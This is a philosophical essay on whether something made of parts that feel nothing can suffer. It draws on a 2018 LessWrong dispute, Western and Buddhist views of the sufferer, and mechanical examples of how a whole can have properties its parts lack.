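# Can Parts That Feel Nothing Make Up Something That Suffers?

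## The argument that suffering needs a feeling thing

Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about how creatures made of ordinary matter can feel pain and misery. A person with a toothache is made of cells, which are made of molecules, which are made of particles. Most people believe that the person feels the toothache and that the particles feel nothing. If both beliefs are true, it is hard to say what in the person's head does the feeling, or why arranging unfeeling particles in a particular way should produce feeling.

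Some philosophers think that feeling comes from arrangement, much as a chair comes from the arrangement of pieces of wood. Others think that the particles do feel, that a soul does the feeling, or that suffering is not what it seems. The question also matters morally. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda*, many philosophers tie moral standing (a being's claim to count for its own sake) to the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. Anyone who takes that view needs to know what sort of thing can have those experiences.

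### A quarrel on LessWrong

In April 2018 the puzzle came up bluntly on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. David Cooper, who described himself there as an independent builder of artificial general intelligence (software with abilities as broad as a person's), had proposed moral rules for such software in *Computational Morality (Part 1)* (2018). His rule was to weigh harm as though one had to live the life of every sentient being in turn, including worms and visiting aliens. One reader did not accept that all sentient beings matter equally.

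Cooper answered by appealing to reincarnation. If a favourite relative came back as a rat, he wrote, a rational person would want to treat the rat well. He thought reincarnation less absurd than the usual alternative, that the thing inside a person that feels appears out of nothing and later turns back into nothing. Nature, he said, only builds composite objects and breaks them up. He said it would be "magic" for a composite to suffer when none of its components does. On 18 April he devoted a separate post to the argument, *Sentience* (2018). Readers voted it down to minus seven and left ninety comments, and the dispute continued under both posts.

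Cooper argued that if suffering is real, something must suffer, and if the atoms in a brain do not suffer, something else must. In his view, pointing to a collection or an arrangement of atoms does not identify the sufferer. He concluded, "No arrangement of non-suffering components can provide everything that's required to support suffering." He also did not accept a pattern or a process as the sufferer. He said that he could not torture the pattern in his wallpaper, and that torturing software would be like torturing the text of an ebook.

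A critic replied that this "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning would also prove things that are plainly false. A chair that is taken apart loses its chairness, the property of being a chair, yet nobody supposes that the chairness must have survived somewhere. The critic added that one can make a brain suffer without making its atoms suffer, just as one can split a chair without splitting its atoms. A comment under *Sentience* makes the same point with the example of catching a ball. Nerves, muscles, tendons and bones catch it together, though no single cell in the hand does, and in the same way a person can suffer without any single neuron suffering.

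Cooper gave two replies about the chair, and they do not fit together well. One was that chairness is imaginary. People project it onto the object, so nothing real disappears when the chair comes apart. The other was that chairness is a compound property, built from component properties. A chair holds up a sitter because of forces between its atoms, and Cooper held that each atom already has those forces. But a compound property of that kind does disappear when the parts come apart, as the critic had said. Throughout, Cooper contrasted chairness with sentience, which he defined as the experience of a feeling. He did not believe that an experience could be a compound of things that are not experiences.

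The worry about things popping in and out of existence adds little to Cooper's argument, because he allowed that composite objects begin and end. A composite sufferer could therefore end at death without any magic, unless something rules out composite sufferers with unfeeling parts, which is the point in dispute. So his case rests on a single principle about wholes and parts, which he defended with the broader claim that nothing is ever more than the sum of its parts. On his account, an electron alone in the universe already has the property that would repel a second electron. The critic replied that atoms in the right arrangement can compute two plus two, though no single atom has that ability. Cooper answered that the ability is itself a compound of the components' properties.

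He may be right about that. But if he is, a whole can do what none of its parts can do, provided that the parts explain it, and the generalisation no longer rules out a suffering brain made of unfeeling atoms. Cooper needs a reason why feeling in particular must already be in the parts, and the wallpaper example doesn't give one. Nobody in the thread claimed that every pattern suffers, and a list of patterns that feel nothing is weak evidence about a very unusual pattern, such as the activity of a living brain.

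### Feeling, suffering and parts

The exchange is heated partly because of its vocabulary. Cooper used "sentience" for feelings in general, including neutral ones such as seeing a colour, and "a sentience" for the thing that has them. The Global Priorities Institute uses "sentience" more narrowly, for the capacity to have experiences that are good or bad for the one who has them. It helps to distinguish feeling, suffering and the sufferer. A feeling is any state there is something it is like to be in, such as tasting salt or having toothache. There is presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. Suffering is feeling that is bad for the one who has it. The sufferer is whatever undergoes the suffering. Calling it a sufferer doesn't assume that it is a soul or that it lasts from one day to the next.

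Some philosophers give objective accounts of suffering, on which a person can suffer without feeling anything bad. They build on everyday speech, in which a football team suffers a defeat and a shoreline suffers erosion. Jennifer Corns holds that to suffer is to have one's agency, or capacity to act, significantly disrupted. On this account, a manager whose colleagues are quietly undermining her would be suffering before she found out. Eleonore Stump holds that a wrongdoer's life suffers because of the evil he does, even if it causes him no pain.

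Defenders of the rival, experiential account point to remorse and grief, which are both clearly suffering. Yet remorse after a wrong moves a person to apologise and make amends, and grief after a death is part of how a healthy person responds to loss. If suffering were simply the disruption of agency or flourishing, a state that serves those ends could not count as suffering. Corns replies that one state can disrupt a person's agency in one respect and serve it in another, as hunger does for someone dangerously overweight. This weakens the argument somewhat. Objectivists could also reply that fitting grief is not really suffering, but that is hard to believe.

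Some experientialists identify suffering with a disagreeable overall feeling. Others reply that toothache, shame and loneliness have no felt quality in common, so they also require a desire for the unpleasant feeling to stop. This makes it doubtful whether newborn babies and animals can suffer, since they may not be able to have desires about their own states of mind. But if a baby can want warmth, it can perhaps want a pain to stop.

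The puzzle about parts arises only for suffering in the experiential sense, where suffering is something felt. A business can suffer losses although no desk or invoice in it feels anything, and this isn't mysterious. A philosopher who prefers an objective account of suffering still faces the same puzzle about how parts that feel nothing can make up something that feels pain.

A property is a way a thing is, such as weighing a kilogram or being a chair. A whole, or composite, is a thing with parts. Those parts can have parts of their own, as when an atom is part of a leg, which is part of a chair. A thing with no parts is called a simple, so the smallest parts are simples.

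### Five claims that cannot all be true

With these terms in place, the dispute comes down to five claims. Each of them has some appeal when taken alone.

1. Suffering is real.
2. Whatever suffering there is, something undergoes it.
3. What undergoes it consists wholly of parts.
4. None of its smallest parts feels anything.
5. A whole cannot feel unless some of its smallest parts feel.

Together, (1) through (5) lead to a contradiction. By (1), some suffering occurs. By (2), some thing S undergoes it. Suffering is a kind of feeling, so S feels. By (3), S is a whole with parts, so by (5), at least one of its smallest parts feels. But by (4), none of them does. The same contradiction follows whatever S is, whether a brain, a nervous system or an entire animal.

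The wording of the last two claims is stricter than Cooper's own, for two reasons. He spoke of "components", and a brain is a component of a person. If (5) asked only for some feeling part, the brain could fill that role for the person and the conflict would seem to vanish. The same demand would then fall on the brain, though, and on whichever region of the brain did the feeling, and so on down until the parts ran out. Stating the claim about the smallest parts goes straight to the end of that descent. (If matter divides for ever, there is no end to reach, and both claims would need rewording.)

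Cooper also moved between two versions of his principle. The comment that began the quarrel describes components that do not suffer, while the post describes components that do not feel anything. A principle that requires suffering parts is easier to doubt than one that requires only feeling parts, because small feelings that are not bad in themselves might conceivably add up to misery, just as two pleasant notes can make an ugly chord. The principle in (5) requires only feeling parts.

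Any four of the claims can be true together, so a way out needs to give up only one.

- Illusionists reject (1): they hold that feelings, as people ordinarily conceive them, do not exist but only seem to.
- Those who reject (2) hold that suffering occurs without belonging to anyone, rather as it can rain without there being a thing that does the raining.
- Those who reject (3) hold that the sufferer is a simple, perhaps a soul or a single particle.
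- Panpsychists reject (4), because they think that the basic constituents of the world have some form of feeling.
- Those who reject (5) hold either that feeling is a compound property, which follows from the properties and arrangement of the parts as being a chair does, or that it is strongly emergent, which means that it depends on the parts but nobody could work it out from them even in principle.

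Cooper insisted on (2) and (5). He accepted (1) provisionally, because he thought pain feels too real to be fake, but he allowed that research might one day show that people's reports of it are fictions. That leaves (3) and (4), and he never chose between them. In *Sentience* he called the thing that feels a "minimalistic soul" and saw no reason why it should not survive death, which suggests a sufferer without parts. In the same post he allowed that the material of a computer processor might be sentient, "just as a rock may be", which suggests that matter itself can feel. When a critic asked where the physical sufferer inside a person was, Cooper replied that this was what he wanted to know.

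His critics mostly rejected (5). When pressed to say what suffers, one of them chose a pattern of activity, and added that the sufferer is a process, not an object. This need not deny (2), though it can sound that way, because a process can be the thing that undergoes the suffering, as a storm can be the thing that gathers strength. The critics did not settle which of the two ways of rejecting (5) they were taking. Talk of chairs and ball-catching suggests that feeling is a compound property. To defend that, they would have to show, or at least make credible, that feeling follows from facts about neurons as catching follows from facts about hands.

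### What suffers, how feeling arises and how anyone can report it

In much of the thread, Cooper asked where the sufferer was, and his critics answered by describing how brains process signals. They were often answering a different question from his, and he often changed the question himself. There are three separate questions here: what suffers, how feeling arises from anything, and how a feeling could cause the words "that hurts".

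The central thought experiment in *Sentience* belongs to the last of these. Cooper imagined a machine in which wires run from a damage sensor to a processor through a "magic box" that contains something able to feel. When the sensor detects damage, it sends a signal into the box, the occupant feels pain, and a second signal goes to the processor, which moves the machine out of danger. If we remove the box and join the wires, the machine behaves exactly as before. Its behaviour also stays the same if we connect the box the wrong way round, so that the occupant feels pleasure when the machine meets damage and pain when it finds a battery to draw power from.

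In this story Cooper assumes from the start that something suffers. The sufferer is the occupant of the box, and it could be a soul, a particle or a composite of unfeeling parts. The machine has no way for the character of the feeling to affect its actions or reports. The thought experiment therefore doesn't support (5), although the post treats the two as a single argument. Cooper came close to granting this. He wrote that even if a pattern could suffer, the mechanism by which the suffering becomes known to the system that reports it would still be missing, and he suggested tracing such reports back to their source in the brain.

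The critic responded that if one can swap the box's contents without changing the behaviour, the important properties must lie in the whole process of detecting damage, reacting to it and avoiding it. This is reasonable as a claim about reports, but it does not explain why the process should feel like anything. Another participant in the thread under *Sentience* raised the same objection after someone suggested that the problem was no deeper than how things that are not tables make up a table. The participant replied that tables raise no deep problem because people can already explain them, whereas nobody can yet explain pain, and that success with tables does not guarantee success with everything else.

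Identifying what suffers does not explain why it feels either. A person can be confident that the whole animal suffers without knowing what about its matter makes it feel. Believers in a simple soul can likewise say what suffers, but they still have to explain why a thing without parts should feel anything, and how its pain leads a person to cry out.

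## The sufferer: whether suffering must belong to someone

David Cooper assumed that suffering must belong to something. His critics on LessWrong mostly argued with him about what the sufferer might be. Some philosophers have questioned whether there has to be a sufferer at all, as Buddhist thinkers did long before them. If suffering can occur without belonging to anything, claim (2) is false, and there is no sufferer whose parts would have to feel.

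People who say that suffering must belong to someone may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the verb "suffers" grammatically needs a subject, as in "Anna suffers". A stronger claim is that every feeling has something that feels it, though this feeler may last no longer than the feeling. The strongest is that a lasting self has a whole series of feelings, so that whatever had Anna's toothache last week has her headache today. The conflict among the five claims requires only a feeler that lasts as long as the suffering, because we can then ask whether its smallest parts feel.

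Grammar alone proves very little about whether suffering must belong to someone, as the examples of rain and the eroding shoreline suggest. Speakers can also describe suffering without mentioning a sufferer, as in "there was terrible suffering that winter".

### A feeler for every feeling

The German logician Gottlob Frege argued in "The Thought" (1918) that feelings need a bearer, someone who has them. A meadow and the frogs in it exist whether or not anyone looks at them, but a walker's impression of green exists only because the walker has it. Frege thought it absurd that a pain, a mood or a wish could exist on its own. He also held that each of them has exactly one bearer. NPTEL's *Gottlob Frege*, a set of Indian university course notes, gives the example of a person with a toothache, whose friend may feel sympathy but doesn't have the pain.

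Frege relied largely on how odd a stray pain sounds. Galen Strawson, in *Radical self-awareness*, gives a reason for the oddity. A pain is a feeling, and by definition a feeling can't exist unless something feels it. Strawson asks readers to imagine that the brain activity that makes up their present experience is the only thing in the universe. In his view a subject would exist too, because otherwise the activity would not be an experience.

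Feeling seems to imply a feeler in a way that rain doesn't imply a rainer, because there is something it is like to have a toothache, and it is hard to see what that could mean unless it is like that for something. Some philosophers answer that experience establishes only that there is subjectivity, not that there is a subject. Strawson replies that he uses "subject" in such a minimal sense that subjectivity is already enough for one. He accepts that nobody can then build anything more into the idea. His argument makes it very hard to deny that there is a sufferer, but leaves almost entirely open what the sufferer is.

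*What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience* separates three uses of the word "subject". The thick subject is the whole human being or animal. The traditional subject is an inner self that can persist through dreamless sleep. The thin subject exists only while there is experience. Strawson guesses that a human thin subject lasts about three seconds at most, so an ordinary waking day contains a great many. He takes each one to be a bout of brain activity involving many neurons, and he suspects that an experience, its content and its subject are a single thing. Someone who agrees with him can accept (2) without believing in any familiar kind of self.

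He also quotes the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who compared an experience to the bending of a branch, which can't happen without a branch. The comparison suggests more than the argument supports, because a branch exists before it bends and usually afterwards, whereas a feeler might exist only while it feels.

### Hume and Lichtenberg against the lasting self

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume reported that whenever he looked into himself he found some particular perception, such as heat, cold, pain or pleasure, and never a self apart from these. He concluded that a person is a bundle of perceptions that follow one another very rapidly.

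This is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a self does the looking, it might not be among the things it finds, much as an eye doesn't see itself. Strawson rejects that comparison, but Hume's argument would need to rule it out. Hume does remove one reason for believing in a lasting self, namely that everyone is supposedly acquainted with one.

Hume also held that perceptions are distinct from one another and could exist separately, with nothing to support them. This seems to deny (2) outright, unless the subject of a pain can be the pain experience itself, as Strawson suspects. In that case, a pain that existed alone would still have a feeler, and the two philosophers would disagree mainly about the word "subject".

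Descartes reasoned that since he was thinking, he must exist. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist and writer of aphorisms, thought this went too far, and that we should say "it thinks" the way we say "it is lightning". We could treat "it hurts" the same way, so that "it" doesn't refer to a sufferer.

Strawson replies that Descartes had assumed very little at that stage. Descartes explicitly left open that the thinker might be only his body. This seems a fair defence, though Lichtenberg still has a good point against anyone who infers a lifelong self from a single thought or pain. His remark is a weaker objection to the idea of a momentary feeler. When there is lightning, charge does move through air, even though the "it" in "it is lightning" refers to neither.

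### The chariot and the missing sufferer

The best-known Buddhist argument against the self appears in the *Milindapañha*, a dialogue between King Milinda and a monk called Nāgasena. Nāgasena tells the king that his own name is only a convenient label and that no person corresponds to it. The king objects that nobody would then keep the monastic rules or reach enlightenment. Nāgasena responds by asking about the chariot in which the king arrived. The king denies that the yoke, the reins, or the goading-stick is the chariot, and he also denies that all the parts together are the chariot. Nāgasena holds that "chariot" is a label people use when such parts are present, and that the same is true of "Nāgasena".

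Chadha and Nichols (2026) point out in *On the Ontology of Composites in Abhidharma Buddhism* that the king concedes the last step much too quickly. Nobody thinks that the reins alone are a chariot, or that parts scattered over a field are one. But once the parts are fitted together and carrying the king, the chariot seems as real as a tree or a house. The argument needs the further premise that parts are real and wholes are not.

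Cooper came close to that premise when he called chairness imaginary. But he never said that the sufferer was a whole, so the premise did not apply to it. Nāgasena applied the same reasoning to persons and accepted the conclusion.

In the fifth century the Buddhist commentator Buddhaghosa stated that result in a verse of the *Visuddhimagga* (XVI.90), a manual of doctrine and practice. He wrote that suffering exists but no sufferer can be found, that there are deeds but no doer, and that there is a path but nobody who travels it. The verse directly denies (2), provided that "sufferer" means anything that undergoes suffering.

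It may mean something narrower. The main target of the Buddhist doctrine of *anātman*, or no-self, is a unified self that endures and owns its experiences. Vasubandhu, who wrote the *Abhidharmakośabhāṣya* around the fourth or fifth century, answered the question of who perceives by saying "consciousness cognises", just as we say "the bell rings". On his account, one moment of consciousness helps to cause the next, and there is no perceiver besides these moments. Strawson sees nothing in Buddhism that conflicts with his own thin subject. Other interpreters disagree. The philosopher Mark Siderits, whom Chadha and Nichols quote, reads the Buddhist position as ruling out even a momentary experiencing subject.

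### Śāntideva's argument for impartial concern

Śāntideva was, by tradition, an eighth-century monk at the Indian monastery of Nālandā. In the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide for those who seek awakening for the sake of all beings, he drew a moral conclusion from the absence of a sufferer. The central verses are 8.101–103, which build on what comes just before them. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

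- (a) A person is a series of events over time and, at any one time, a collection of parts.
- (b) Series and collections are not real in their own right.
- (c) So no person is real in that way, and suffering ultimately has no owner.
- (d) Suffering is bad, and everyone agrees that we should prevent it.
- (e) Only ownership could justify putting the prevention of one's own suffering first.
- (f) So we should either prevent all suffering alike or prevent none of it.
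- (g) Nobody accepts "none", so each of us should care equally about all suffering, wherever it occurs.

The Indian commentator Prajñākaramati explained (b) with two examples. A queue of ants is nothing apart from ants arranged one after another, and an army is nothing apart from elephants, horses and foot soldiers. An opponent who says "this pain is mine" relies on an owner that is likewise nothing apart from its parts.

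According to Priest, Garfield and Jenkins, in *The Śāntideva Passage*, one standard interpretation uses Abhidharma, the scholastic Buddhist tradition to which Vasubandhu's treatise belongs, to explain why (b) doesn't rule out pains as well. On that view, everything reduces to *dharmas*, which are simple, momentary events or qualities, some physical and some mental. A momentary pain is a dharma, and being unbearable is its own nature. Persons are composites of dharmas. The pain is therefore ultimately real, but the person who has it is not.

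This interpretation fits awkwardly with Śāntideva's own school, Madhyamaka, which holds that nothing is ultimately real, not even pain. Priest and colleagues note that if we could disregard whatever exists only by convention, we could disregard suffering too. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, suggests that Śāntideva was arguing from his opponents' premises to show that even they ought to be altruists.

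The history of the text may also explain some of the strain. A much shorter, older version survives, and the passages on ownerless suffering appear to be a later editor's additions. The older version compares beings to the parts of one body, in which the hand protects the foot. It encourages readers to identify with others, whereas the editor wanted them to give up the standpoint of a self altogether. Some scholars read the whole passage as a meditation exercise. Others follow the fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator rGyal tshab, who read Śāntideva as arguing that suffering is bad wherever it occurs and that anyone who favours their own must say what makes it special. That argument does not depend on whether suffering has owners.

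The step from ownerless suffering to impartial concern is doubtful in any case. Harris argues that if the close links between a person today and the same person tomorrow give her a reason to prevent tomorrow's pain, they also give her a reason to put it ahead of a stranger's. But if the links count for nothing, because persons are fictions, she may have no reason to care about tomorrow's pain at all, or about anyone else's. The appeal to universal agreement in (d) doesn't help much, since people agree only that we should prevent the suffering of people and animals. When Harris imagines a world in which suffering occurs only as isolated flashes, connected to no other mental events, he has no intuition about whether anyone ought to remove it.

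Siderits answers part of this by treating the idea of a lasting person as a tool for reducing pain. People floss their teeth because they think of the future toothache as theirs, and this works well because each of us is usually best placed to prevent pain in one particular body. On his view, the real reason to floss is just that the toothache would be bad, so when somebody else's pain is worse and as easy to prevent, we should set the idea of a lasting person aside.

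In *Altruism in the charnel ground* (2018), Harris doubts that reducing pain is the only use of the idea of a lasting person. He draws on the philosopher Susan Wolf's reply to Derek Parfit, who held that a person's existence over time consists in more particular facts, such as links of memory and intention. Wolf replied that even so, we have practical reasons to care about whole lives, because only beings who think of themselves as lasting can raise children, keep up friendships or carry out long projects. Harris finds a Buddhist answer to Wolf earlier in Śāntideva's chapter, where Śāntideva imagines visiting a charnel ground and looking at the rotting corpses. On this view, ordinary projects and relationships end in loss and bring no real satisfaction while they last. Anyone who accepts this view has less reason to value whole lives as Wolf does, but most people don't accept it, and without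 it her objection stands.

### Pain without a subject

Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, objected to an earlier step in the argument, saying that a pain without a subject makes no sense. If he is right, (c) is false, and the moral steps that follow lose their support. Williams also argued that Śāntideva had to deny persons even in the everyday sense, because as long as I can tell myself apart from someone else, I can go on putting myself first. But without everyday persons, he said, there is nobody to help anyone, and the path that Śāntideva recommends disappears.

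Harris and Barbra Clayton, another scholar of the text, both reject the second complaint. In their view, Śāntideva can accept that everyday persons exist and that we can tell them apart. He denies that the difference between them justifies favouritism, just as an opponent of discrimination can admit that people differ in skin colour and deny that this should affect how we treat them. Harris is more cautious about the first complaint. He grants free-floating pains for the sake of argument and rests his case on the dilemma. Clayton reads Śāntideva as holding that pains are abhorrent by nature and that this is reason enough to remove them.

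None of these replies explains how there could be a pain that nothing feels. Siderits's account explains only why it is useful to assign pains to lasting persons. Defenders of ownerless suffering would also have to say that some feelings are bad without being bad for anyone, because if suffering is feeling that is bad for the one who has it, suffering that nobody has is a contradiction. Strawson argues that if intense pain could somehow occur without a subject, there would be no point in stopping it, because no one would be suffering.

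Śāntideva's moral argument may not need pains without owners. Suppose that every pain has a feeler and that no feeler lasts more than a few seconds. Next year's toothache will then belong to a different feeler from the one who flosses now to prevent it. Śāntideva argues similarly in verses 97–98: a person protects her future body even though it cannot hurt her now, so she can't ignore a stranger's pain on the grounds that it doesn't hurt her. Priest and colleagues object that a person's present affects her own future in a way that it doesn't affect a stranger's. Someone who drinks too much tonight, for example, will have the hangover tomorrow. The objection is reasonable, but it is equally strong whether pains have brief owners or none. Śāntideva could therefore accept (2) in its modest form and lose very little.

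### If wholes are unreal, suffering may be unreal too

The chariot argument leads to a more serious problem. It rules out a real sufferer because the sufferer has parts, but suffering may have parts too. Chadha and Nichols present this as three statements, and Siderits believes Abhidharma philosophers cannot consistently accept all three: no composite is real, conscious episodes are composites, and conscious episodes are real.

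In Abhidharma, even an experience as simple as seeing blue is composite. It contains bare awareness, attention to the blue, some discrimination of it from other colours, a feeling tone such as coolness, and several other factors, which all arise and pass away together. Siderits accepts that no composites are real and concludes that conscious episodes are not ultimately real. Anyone who accepts his conclusion must give up (1) as well as (2). Chadha and Nichols think this would wreck Buddhism, because meditation requires real experiences. They reject the claim that no composites are real.

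They base their case on how Vasubandhu decides what is real. On their reading, a thing is what he calls *substantially* real if and only if it has effects, and being simple is a further status that only dharmas have. Vasubandhu argues against persons on the ground that they have no effects, when he could easily have just pointed out that a person is not a dharma. He argues that the sense organs and their objects fully explain perception, so adding a person explains nothing more.

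Some composites pass the test. An eye, for example, consists of many atoms and helps cause visual consciousness. A later commentator, Yaśomitra, compared such cases to a crowd dragging a log, with each person contributing some strength. The eye's power is thus the sum of small powers of the same kind in its atoms. Chadha and Nichols argue that an episode of seeing blue is different, because none of its factors has even a slight capacity to see blue by itself. Yet the whole episode causes a further mental event that the separate factors cannot cause, the thought that something is blue. They conclude that Vasubandhu is committed to some form of emergentism about mental composites, meaning that such a composite makes a causal contribution that its parts do not fully account for.

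Their argument contrasts seeing blue with a fireball. Water poured on burning oil expands violently and carries burning droplets into the air. The oil and water together do everything the fireball does. Vasubandhu dismisses persons for that kind of reason, so if he thought seeing blue was like a fireball, he should have dismissed it too.

The eye is a problem for this reasoning. Vasubandhu counts it as real, though its powers also come entirely from its atoms. A composite can therefore pass his test even when its parts fully explain what it does. Chadha and Nichols can answer that the eye's atoms all share one kind of power, whereas the factors in seeing blue do not. But this shows only that seeing blue isn't a sum. Being a chair isn't a sum either, since no piece of wood is slightly a chair, yet chairs seem to follow entirely from their parts.

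Chadha and Nichols leave open how strong Vasubandhu's emergentism is. They distinguish weak from strong emergence by whether the dharmas and their causal relations settle everything that happens, which is close to asking whether someone who knew all the dharmas could predict the rest. In Buddhist texts, the Buddha knows how a person's actions will bear fruit, but the texts don't establish that he works this out from dharmas alone. The Cārvākas, an earlier Indian school of materialists, had compared thinking to wine's power to intoxicate, which arises from ingredients that lack it. Vasubandhu could have drawn on that idea, but he didn't need to derive mind from matter, because he was a dualist who counted sensation and attention among his basic constituents, alongside earth and water.

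### The Buddhist Personalists

Vasubandhu directed much of his argument at fellow Buddhists, the Personalists (Pudgalavādins). They believed in a real person who suffers, acts and is reborn. To avoid bringing back the permanent self, they held that the person is neither the same as the bodily and mental constituents nor separate from them. They compared the person to a fire, which depends on its fuel but is not the fuel.

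Their position keeps (2) in a fairly strong form, with a sufferer that lasts through a life and beyond. Vasubandhu objected that nobody perceives such a person and nobody needs to infer one, since the constituents account for everything the person supposedly does. Many people today would partly agree with the Personalists. They think a person depends on a body and brain, persists as their atoms are replaced, and is not a soul. Vasubandhu's challenge applies to them too, because they would need to explain what the person contributes beyond the activity of the parts. They might reply that the person's contribution is just that activity. Vasubandhu allowed something similar for the eye, and it isn't obvious why persons should meet a higher standard.

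### Feeling that a pain is one's own

In *Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2016) connects suffering with ownership in another way. He proposes four necessary conditions for suffering. The creature must be conscious. It must have a conscious self-model, roughly the brain's picture of the whole creature, body and mind. A state with negative value must enter that self-model. And the model must be "transparent", which means that the creature can't experience it as a model, so the pain seems really awful and really its own.

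On this account, suffering is essentially forced identification. A creature in pain experiences the bad state as a state of itself, wants it to end and cannot distance itself from it. Metzinger therefore takes the smallest unit of suffering to be a single moment in which a transparent self-model contains something negative. He adds that the conditions do not depend on biology, so a conscious robot with a transparent model of its own body could meet them.

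According to (2), something undergoes the suffering. Metzinger adds that it must experience the suffering as its own. A very simple animal might feel something unpleasant without having any sense of itself, and in his terms it would not suffer. This is narrower than ordinary usage, in which it seems enough that the feeling is bad for the animal. Metzinger offers his conditions as a working concept for further research. As a precaution, he recommends that any system with even a rudimentary conscious self-model should count morally, because it might suffer.

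His account also helps explain Buddhist practice. Metzinger says that removing any one of the four conditions could reduce suffering, and he identifies removing the self-model with the route that Buddhist philosophy has explored for twenty-five centuries. If he is right, someone who really stopped experiencing pains as *mine* would stop suffering, though the pains might continue. Harris considers a related idea, that pain becomes suffering only when a person interprets it as bad. For example, a marathon runner may enjoy exhaustion that would make someone else miserable. Harris doubts that this idea covers every case, since a moment of deep depression doesn't seem to be a neutral sensation with a gloomy interpretation added.

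But a pain can still belong to someone who has lost the sense of owning it. A meditator who no longer feels that a pain is hers is still a living creature with a nervous system, and the pain occurs in her, not in the person beside her. A change in how pain feels to her could be excellent evidence about what makes pain so bad, but it couldn't establish that no one feels the pain.

### What remains without a sufferer

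If (2) is false and suffering simply occurs, the five claims no longer contradict one another, but we can restate the puzzle without mentioning a sufferer. An episode of suffering takes place in a brain and, as far as anyone can tell, consists of the activity of cells and, in the end, of particles. None of the smallest pieces of that activity is a feeling. If it would be magic for a *thing* to feel when none of its parts do, it ought to be equally magical for an *episode* to be a feeling when none of its parts are. These statements about episodes correspond to (3), (4) and (5), and together with (1) they are inconsistent even without (2).

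Abhidharma philosophers avoid this version because they count momentary feelings among the basic constituents of reality, so they never have to build feeling from things that lack it. This amounts to rejecting the counterpart of (4). Hume's bundle theory has the same advantage as long as perceptions are its only materials. The Buddhist denial of a sufferer does not itself provide this advantage, so someone who thinks that pains consist of the activity of ordinary matter can't solve the problem by adopting that denial.

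Such a person gains little by rejecting (2). If Strawson is right that a feeling involves a feeler, whatever explains how unfeeling activity can amount to a pain will also explain how there comes to be something that feels it.

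## Compound properties: how a whole has what its parts lack

Cooper defended claim (5) with the broader rule that a whole is never more than the sum of its parts. If no whole could have a property that all its smallest parts lacked, then nothing made entirely of parts that feel nothing could feel. We can test the rule on ordinary objects, where people mostly agree about what the parts are and what the whole can do.

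### Sums and arrangements

Some properties of a whole are totals of its parts' properties. *Clarke, Collins and Compounds* (Attfield, 1977) gives the examples of a horse and cart, which weigh as much as the horse, wheels and bodywork together, and a wall, whose height is the sum of the heights of its bricks and mortar. Even a total gives the whole a property that no part has. *Emergence* (Kim, 2006) discusses a one-kilogram bronze statue whose parts all have some mass, though none has a mass of one kilogram. So the rule that a whole can't have a property its parts lack is plausible only for kinds of property, such as having mass, and not for exact amounts.

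The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, set out what it takes for a property of a whole to be a mere aggregate of its parts' properties. The property must meet four conditions:

1. It stays the same if we rearrange the parts, or exchange some of them for others of the relevant kind.
2. If we add or remove parts, it changes in amount at most.
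3. It stays the same if we take the whole apart and put the parts together again in different groupings.
4. The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

Mass meets all four conditions. If we saw up a five-kilogram chair and shuffle the pieces, they and the sawdust still weigh five kilograms in total. Volume fails the fourth condition when hard solids of different sizes pack together. A litre of sand poured into a litre of pebbles fills less than two litres, because the sand runs into the gaps. Uranium's capacity to sustain a chain reaction fails the second and the fourth, since two lumps that are each too small to sustain one may do so when pushed together. The stability of a pile of rocks meets the fewest conditions. For example, moving one rock from the bottom to the top can bring the pile down.

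An aggregate can be a product as well as a sum. If three amplifiers in a row multiply a signal by two, three and four, the signal comes out 24 times as strong whatever their order, and Wimsatt counts this as an aggregate. But he points out that this holds only for perfect amplifiers. Real ones distort very weak and very strong signals, so their order matters, and connecting some of them side by side also changes the result. He thinks that true aggregates are rare, and that people overestimate how common they are because they overlook rearrangements that nobody has a reason to try. His safest examples are conserved quantities in physics, such as energy, momentum and net electric charge.

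An electronic oscillator, a circuit in which current flows back and forth at a steady rate, is at the other extreme. Its parts can be a coil, a capacitor (which stores charge), a resistor and a source of voltage. None of them oscillates by itself. In the circuit, charge leaves the capacitor through the coil, and the coil keeps the current going after the capacitor is empty, so the capacitor charges in the opposite direction and the cycle repeats. If the resistance is small, the frequency is 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the coil's inductance and C is the capacitor's capacitance. Before connecting the parts, an engineer can calculate that a one-millihenry coil and a one-microfarad capacitor will give about 5,000 cycles a second.

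Wimsatt calls every property that fails one of his conditions "emergent", and in *Aggregativity* (1997) he wrote that most scientists use the word for any property that depends on how the parts are organised. This usage covers far more than strong emergence. An oscillator's frequency is emergent in Wimsatt's sense, though anyone with the formula can calculate it.

### Why a chair holds up a sitter

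A chair shows the same thing without electronics. A person of 80 kilograms weighs about 785 newtons. If they sit on a chair with four legs and the load is even, each leg carries about 196 newtons, ignoring the chair's own weight. A sound wooden leg can carry many times that.

Besides being strong enough, the chair must not tip over. It stays upright as long as the sitter's centre of mass, the point at which the weight in effect acts, is above the area between the chair's feet. Suppose the front feet are 40 centimetres ahead of the rear feet, and the centre of mass is x centimetres ahead of the rear feet. If the chair is not turning, the turning effects of the forces about the rear feet must cancel, so the front legs carry 785 × x/40 newtons of the sitter's weight and the rear legs carry the rest.

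For a sitter in the middle, x is 20 and each leg carries the 196 newtons already mentioned. When the sitter leans 10 centimetres forward, each front leg carries about 294 newtons and each rear leg about 98. Another 10 centimetres puts the whole weight on the front legs. Beyond that point, the chair tips because the floor can't hold the rear feet down.

No leg could do this job alone. A single leg four centimetres square, fixed under the middle of the seat, would support the sitter only while the centre of mass stayed within two centimetres of the middle. Three legs at three corners of a square seat are not enough either, because the middle of the seat lies on the edge of the triangle between the feet, and the sitter falls after the slightest lean towards the empty corner.

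The chair has a power that each leg lacks, and that power is not an aggregate by Wimsatt's conditions. Swapping two identical legs makes no difference, but moving all four to one corner ruins the chair. Removing a leg or two can end the power instead of reducing it. The legs also depend on one another, since each keeps the seat from tipping off the others.

Ordinary mechanics explains how a chair can hold someone up. The calculation uses the sitter's weight, the strength and position of the legs, and the same laws that apply to bridges and ladders. The forces between atoms that Cooper pointed to still act when the chair lies in pieces on the floor, but the atoms must also be in the right places to hold anyone up.

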